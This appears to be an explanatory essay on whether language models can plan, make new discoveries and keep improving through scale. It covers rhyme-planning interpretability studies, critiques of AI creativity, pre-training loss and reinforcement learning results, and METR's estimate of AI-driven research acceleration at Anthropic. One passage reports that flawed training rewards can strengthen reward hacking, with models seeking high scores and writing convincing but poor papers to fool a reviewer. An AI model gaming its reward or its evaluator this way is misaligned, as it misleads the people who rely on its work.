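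Writing out its working before answering would help a model a lot with these tasks. The researchers say that the sibling task needs no leap if the model can write the parent first. A reasoning model can do that by choosing "sneakers" and then looking for two words that lead to it. It could also write out a circle in order and then scramble the links. The researchers limit their argument to learning from examples and make no prediction about reinforcement learning or step-by-step reasoning. However, they doubt that written reasoning is an efficient way to find varied ideas, since a model might have to list a huge number of candidates.

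The small tasks also leave out most of what makes creative work valuable. A sibling pair is either valid or invalid, so the task can't measure qualities like whether a joke is funny. The experiments are good evidence that next-token training encourages copying when examples are scarce and the output depends on a hidden choice, but they are little evidence that large models can't make such choices.

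### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of a plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound.

Anthropic researchers gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

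The team then altered those features to test whether they affected the writing. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led towards "habit". When they added a feature for "green" at the line break of a poem about books, the new line was about shelves "vibrant and green". They repeated this in 25 randomly chosen poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the change worked only at the line break.

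This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chose an ending and wrote towards it. But the team found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some plans. They also say the method gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are their successes.

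Not all models work this way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested the carrot poem on a version of Gemma with about 2 billion weights and found no evidence of planning. The model seemed to improvise, picking a rhyme near the end based on sounds and themes. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that signs of planning increased with model size and with training to follow instructions.

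Studies of larger models differ on when planning starts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger models began the second line with little planning, and that features for the end of a line became active about halfway through. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about the coming rhyme at the line break, again mainly in larger models.

These findings may be compatible. *Where's the Plan?* used probes, simple programs that predict the rhyme from a model's internal activity. A probe can succeed because the activity still contains the sound of the first line, even if the model is not using that sound to plan. Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity and got a different line, which is better evidence of a plan.

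In a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the Anthropic researchers gave an example that helps explain why a model could learn to plan a rhyme from ordinary text but not the first step on a star map. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it has to anticipate the next word to some degree. A model that gets slightly better at anticipating the noun also gets slightly better at choosing the article, so training can improve this ability gradually. Training can't improve search on the star map this way, because a partly correct search doesn't make the model any better at predicting the first step.

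These results show that a model that writes one token at a time can still look ahead. But a line of verse is very short, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can stick to a business strategy for a year.

### Zahavy's missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction works out what follows from a rule. Induction finds a rule that fits many observations. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, as when someone finds an unexpected footprint and infers that a visitor came by. Zahavy accepts that language models can reason and prove theorems, and he argues that they do deduction and induction well. But he thinks they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump from experience to new axioms, which scientific invention requires.

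His main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. By the early twentieth century, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist released would seem to fall together, whatever they were made of, as they do under gravity. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks reaching this conclusion depended on a bodily sense of falling and acceleration that a model trained on text doesn't have. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds where they can act and observe the results.

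Zahavy concedes that a current model might notice that Newton's physics conflicted with the theory of electromagnetism. He thinks it could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, and even find the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the 2026 proofs don't refute it.

He makes a good case that general relativity didn't come from finding patterns in a large dataset. The claim that models therefore need simulated sensation is much weaker. Einstein's reports about his own thinking are evidence of how he found the idea, but there may be other ways to find it. Published work already described the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which the thought experiment explains. Ernst Mach's work, which led Einstein to doubt that unaccelerated motion was special, was also in print. The thought experiment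 fits in a paragraph, so a text-only model could in principle write one like it and work out its consequences.

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced Elenchos, a direct test of abduction in which models have to infer hidden explanations for behaviour. The title suggests that models notice the signs and miss the cause. This fits Zahavy's view, but even a perfect score wouldn't refute him, since finding a hidden explanation in a prepared test is much easier than proposing a new law of physics.

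A better test would be whether a model can rediscover a breakthrough from what people knew beforehand. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an expert committee choose a historical breakthrough and give an AI system only the knowledge available before it. If a text-only model passed this test with a physical principle that was new at the time, Zahavy's claim would be false.

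The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity. But Einstein had the idea about acceleration and gravity in 1907 and had published it by 1911, so the model could read about the jump that Zahavy says it can't make. A fair test of Zahavy's claim would need a cutoff before 1907 and a prompt that doesn't mention falling observers or sealed boxes.

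Existing models of this kind are probably too small for their failure to be strong evidence. *GPT-1905* has an early enough cutoff, but only 3.29 billion weights and about 40 billion tokens of training text. Talkie, the model in The Decoder's article, has 13 billion weights and learned from text up to 1930. A more informative experiment would be to train two larger systems on the same old text and give only one of them access to a simulated physical world. If only the system with the simulation found the principle, Zahavy would have good evidence for his proposed remedy.

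### Collins and the scientific community

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades studying scientists, thinks AI lacks the social part of intelligence, because human intelligence exists in groups more than in individual brains. Just as no single person created English or controls how it changes, scientists develop the language they need for an unexpected problem as a group. Collins says AI can't make a genuine discovery in frontier science without taking part in such a group.

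His example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Its data already fitted the laws, so it only had to find the pattern. Kepler also had to decide what to look for and what counted as a result.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) supports this with a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper in their field. They relied partly on unwritten knowledge that specialists build up by talking to each other. If specialists ignore a paper without publishing a reply, a model that learns from text has little evidence that it should ignore the paper.

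This disadvantage may not be permanent. Scientists can include an agent in their email discussions and meetings, or write down more of their reasons. Collins could accept this, since he objects to AI working without the community. His claim would then be that a model needs access to the community, and next-token prediction wouldn't rule out a discovery.

The Unique Games proof gives his view some support even in mathematics, because Moshkovitz, not the model, gave the new code the name and description that other researchers will probably use. But the model constructed the code before anyone had named it, so it can be possible to invent something without also inventing the language for it.

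Collins's claim needs a test that people agree on in advance, because scientists have to accept any discovery before it becomes established, and someone could always credit the scientific community afterwards. Researchers could give a model raw measurements from a field where specialists still disagree about what is signal and what is noise. Without access to the specialists' conversations, the model would have to decide which measurements to trust and propose a new concept to explain them. If later experiments supported its choices and specialists adopted the concept, that would count strongly against Collins.

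The argument about fringe papers is easier to test. Researchers could ask a model to predict which new papers specialists will ignore, while the specialists privately record their own judgments. If the model agreed with the specialists about as often as they agreed with each other, before any of their opinions appeared in print, it could make that judgment without access to their conversations.

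## Whether more scale will close the gaps

Zahavy and Collins think language models lack something that more training on text won't supply. The opposing view is that developers can close the gaps in planning and creativity by scaling up what they already use.

### What "scaling" refers to

People use "scaling" for at least four things:

- more computing for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token;
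- more computing for reinforcement learning;
- more computing each time the model answers, which pays for longer working, repeated attempts or several agents;
- better algorithms, data and scaffolds, which get more out of the same computing.

The last of these isn't really scale, but anyone who extends a trend in measured ability is counting its effects too.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that help separate pre-training from reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pre-training loss of his company's models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

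Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, the usual formula is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it leaves out whatever that stage adds. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company also uses its own text and units, so nobody can compare a loss at Anthropic directly with one at OpenAI.

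Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind such an index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can compare two models that took different tests. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

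| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Kaplan attributes gains like this to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than any of the others, gained only 10 points. Both kinds of training helped, but someone who tracked pre-training alone would have expected GPT-4.5 to beat o3.

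Pre-training progress sped up again in 2026. Anthropic's loss had stayed at 0.279 for three versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025. It had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026, and was 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November that scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the index. Bigger training runs don't seem to be the main reason. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan thinks algorithms account for most of the growth in ability over the past few years. Anthropic gave only an upper limit on training compute for most models, so outsiders can't work out exactly how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from algorithms.

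Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments, produce artificial training text and do reinforcement learning. Anthropic's recent progress is therefore evidence for scaling if the word includes the computing researchers use to find better algorithms, but evidence against it if the word means only bigger training runs.

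Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* concludes that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 5 × 10²³ three years later. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed fell by 16 to 60 times per year from 2023 to 2025. It looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, which often come from developers who are catching up. Such developers can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, so the higher estimate is better evidence of how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls than of how quickly new abilities appear.

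### The case for expecting the gaps to close

The argument that scaling will close the gaps has three premises:

- Measured ability has risen steadily as developers increased these inputs.
- The trend hasn't broken.
- The failures that remain are of the same kind as those that models have already overcome.

The record supports the first premise, but it doesn't show which input produced the gains. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that METR's time horizon and training compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. Two quantities that grow exponentially will track each other closely whether or not one causes the other. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, halving compute's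 growth rate would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen. Over three years, the horizon would then grow about 6-fold instead of 35-fold.

The trend has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined. This supports the expectation that the gaps will close, but it makes long extrapolations less reliable, because the faster trend began with a new method and nobody knows how long its gains will last or when the next new method will arrive.

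The same improvement in prediction also doesn't always produce the same gain in ability. According to 机器之心, METR calculated that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than before, while scores on Epoch's index have not accelerated comparably.

The third premise is the weakest. Models have overcome many failures people once thought permanent, including those on the arithmetic puzzle, the renamed blocks and long-open conjectures. In all of these, a program or a proof checker can check the answer. The remaining failures include overlooking the important result in an experiment and preferring their own work to better work by people. These may be the same kind of failure, but there are reasons to suspect that they are different.

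### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

One reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning might only make a model more reliable at things it can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, code and questions about images.

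They measured ability by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that a model makes 10 attempts and 2 succeed. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts, and 56 of them leave out both successes. So pass@5 is about 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A simpler calculation takes the success rate to be 20% and gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, but this method comes out too low on average.

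The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Given enough attempts, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100 and no chance on the other 20. After training, it has an 80% chance on 50 of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 4% to 40%. But the base model overtakes the trained one at 20 attempts per problem, and with 100 attempts it would solve about 80 problems and the trained model about 50. Training concentrates the model's probability on methods that often work and drops some that worked occasionally, much as preference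 tuning can narrow a model's range of stories.

Lucky guesses might explain part of the result. One of the tests was AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given question about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' successful answers to hard problems and found that most of those problems had at least one answer with correct reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, which has to pass a set of tests.

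*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model often succeeded where the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model already did well, pass@k at high k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

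Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offered a way to reconcile these results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the problems were slightly beyond what the model could do, but not when they were easy or far out of reach. Results from such small models are weak evidence about the largest ones, but the explanation makes sense, since there is nothing to reward if a model never succeeds.

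Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, that can make a large difference on a long task. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would raise its chance of completing a 1,000-step proof from about one in 23,000 to more than one in three. The base model could in some sense already produce the proof, but too rarely to be useful in practice.

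Yue and colleagues' argument is therefore a poor reason to expect progress to stop, but it does suggest that progress depends on a supply of problems that are just hard enough and some way of recognising a success. Developers have both in mathematics and code.

### Work that no program can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly. But they object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. When they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research for their own project, CRUX, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

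The objection is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards what a checker can measure. A developer could replace the checker with a written marking scheme or a second model, but the training would also reward whatever fools that scheme or model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan has described this problem at Anthropic, which uses thousands of training environments. He said that a flaw in the rewards of even one can strengthen misaligned behaviour and a tendency to seek high scores for their own sake. A model trained to write research papers for an imperfect reviewer might learn to write papers that are convincing but not good.

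The reply is that skills carry over. A model that learns to catch its own mistakes in algebra might also catch a bad assumption in an experiment. Some evidence supports this. METR's staff rated this year's evaluation designs well above last year's, and Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts at planning experiments in TasteVal. But TasteVal gives models regular scores, and they may do much worse without them. Neither result shows whether the skills carried over, because companies may have trained models on similar tasks.

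The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that ability on checkable tasks grows tenfold in a year and ability on open-ended tasks threefold. The gap would widen even though open-ended work was improving fast. To test whether this is happening, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks and have people judge the results blind. A set of rejected papers shows that the agents fell short at one time, but not whether they are falling further behind. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which would begin to answer this.

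### Learning on the job

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel gave a different reason for doubt in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than 100 hours building small tools from language models for podcast jobs such as rewriting transcripts. The models did these jobs passably, but they didn't get better with practice. An employee who starts out equally mediocre learns from corrections, notices what the audience likes and gradually becomes useful.

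Patel compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play well from reading the instructions, however good they became. Similarly, ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so the user can only improve the prompt.

Learning on the job is a separate problem from completing long tasks. METR's time horizons compare models with people new to a job, so a model with a horizon of a week may match a newcomer's first week. An employee with three years at the company knows things that no newcomer does, and the horizon doesn't measure whether a model could learn them.

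The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, which researchers call continual learning, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which a model reads a passage, writes its own study notes, and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for notes that led to better answers later. Its accuracy on questions about the passages, answered without the text, rose from about 33% to 47%. But over successive updates, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages.

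External notes avoid this problem because they don't change the weights. They work well for facts and rules, such as a list of suppliers to avoid. They are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words, which was Patel's point about the saxophone. A model also has to follow its notes, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't always do in YC-Bench.

Patel's objection is somewhat weaker now than when he made it. Agents with good notes, tests and lists of unfinished work have rewritten programs of half a million lines or more. Companies also release new models every few weeks, and can train them on what went wrong with the previous ones. Such training helps with common mistakes, but it doesn't teach a model the habits of one company or the tastes of one podcast's audience. The objection is still a good reason to doubt that a model can replace an experienced employee, but a weaker reason to doubt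 that it can finish a long project with written requirements.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI speeds up AI research, developers might remove these weaknesses sooner than past trends suggest. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data on models, computing and headcount, and held about fifteen interviews.

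METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

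Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors. The main published measurement is growth on Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 80% figure depends on evidence that outsiders can't see.

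Summaries of the finding can easily omit that it is limited to well-specified tasks. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. Lorica (2026) is more careful, noting in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. Faster progress on well-specified tasks might not bring any progress on the other side of Kapoor and colleagues' chasm.

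METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. She works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

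1. Ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of the growth and only the algorithms have sped up, the algorithms must now be improving three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing). With the same computing, labour has to increase 4-fold to double progress and 9-fold to triple it.
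3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure, but this is weak support because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The calculation also depends heavily on its second step, which assumes that the computing available for experiments grew no faster than before.

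Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress requires about 3.5 times as much labour if computing stays on its old path, but only twice as much if computing for experiments also doubles. In the second case, labour accounts for only 55% of the acceleration. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can use far more computing for experiments without making its training runs grow faster.

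Part of this dispute is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could also credit AI with the effect of that computing. But forecasts depend heavily on which input caused the progress, because AI can multiply labour far more easily than it can multiply chips.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions people draw from the assessment. He now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to think. He has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which automated research accelerates progress until it produces superintelligence. Such an explosion would require each improvement in AI to lead to the next one faster, even with a fixed supply of computing power.

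Davidson thinks the report rules out the view that extra labour hardly helps without extra computing, because Anthropic has already sped up without hitting such a limit. His argument depends on the assumption that Tadepalli questions. If computing for experiments did grow faster, the last year is a poor test of what labour can do alone. Davidson himself thinks a shortage of computing could slow research later, but he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if no explosion follows.

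### What forecasters disagree about

Predictions range from months to decades. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In June 2025, Patel guessed that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

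*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, produced much later dates. Its 2,778 respondents answered in late 2023, before reasoning models existed. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the wording must account for much of the 69-year difference.

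Today's forecasters also disagree partly because they chose different milestones. Todd's date is for research at one company, where much of the work is code and experiments with measurable results, while Patel's covers any white-collar job. They could both be right. Kapoor and colleagues add that even very capable AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, so its effects may come later than the abilities being forecast.

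Other disagreements are about facts that researchers could discover. One is whether AI that has become very good at checkable work can also choose research directions. People who expect that it can will predict an earlier date for full automation. Another is how much the need for experiments limits progress. Faster thinking helps much less if testing a new idea takes a large training run than if a small one would do. A third is whether developers have to solve continual learning first, as Patel thinks, or whether an AI that could do most AI research without it might help them find a method that works.

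Good forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli used, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. One underestimate doesn't show that the next forecast will also be too low, particularly when most of the evidence for the first error is redacted.

Companies may also decide to slow down. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Cotra and Todd made their extrapolations earlier that month, so neither could have accounted for the delay.
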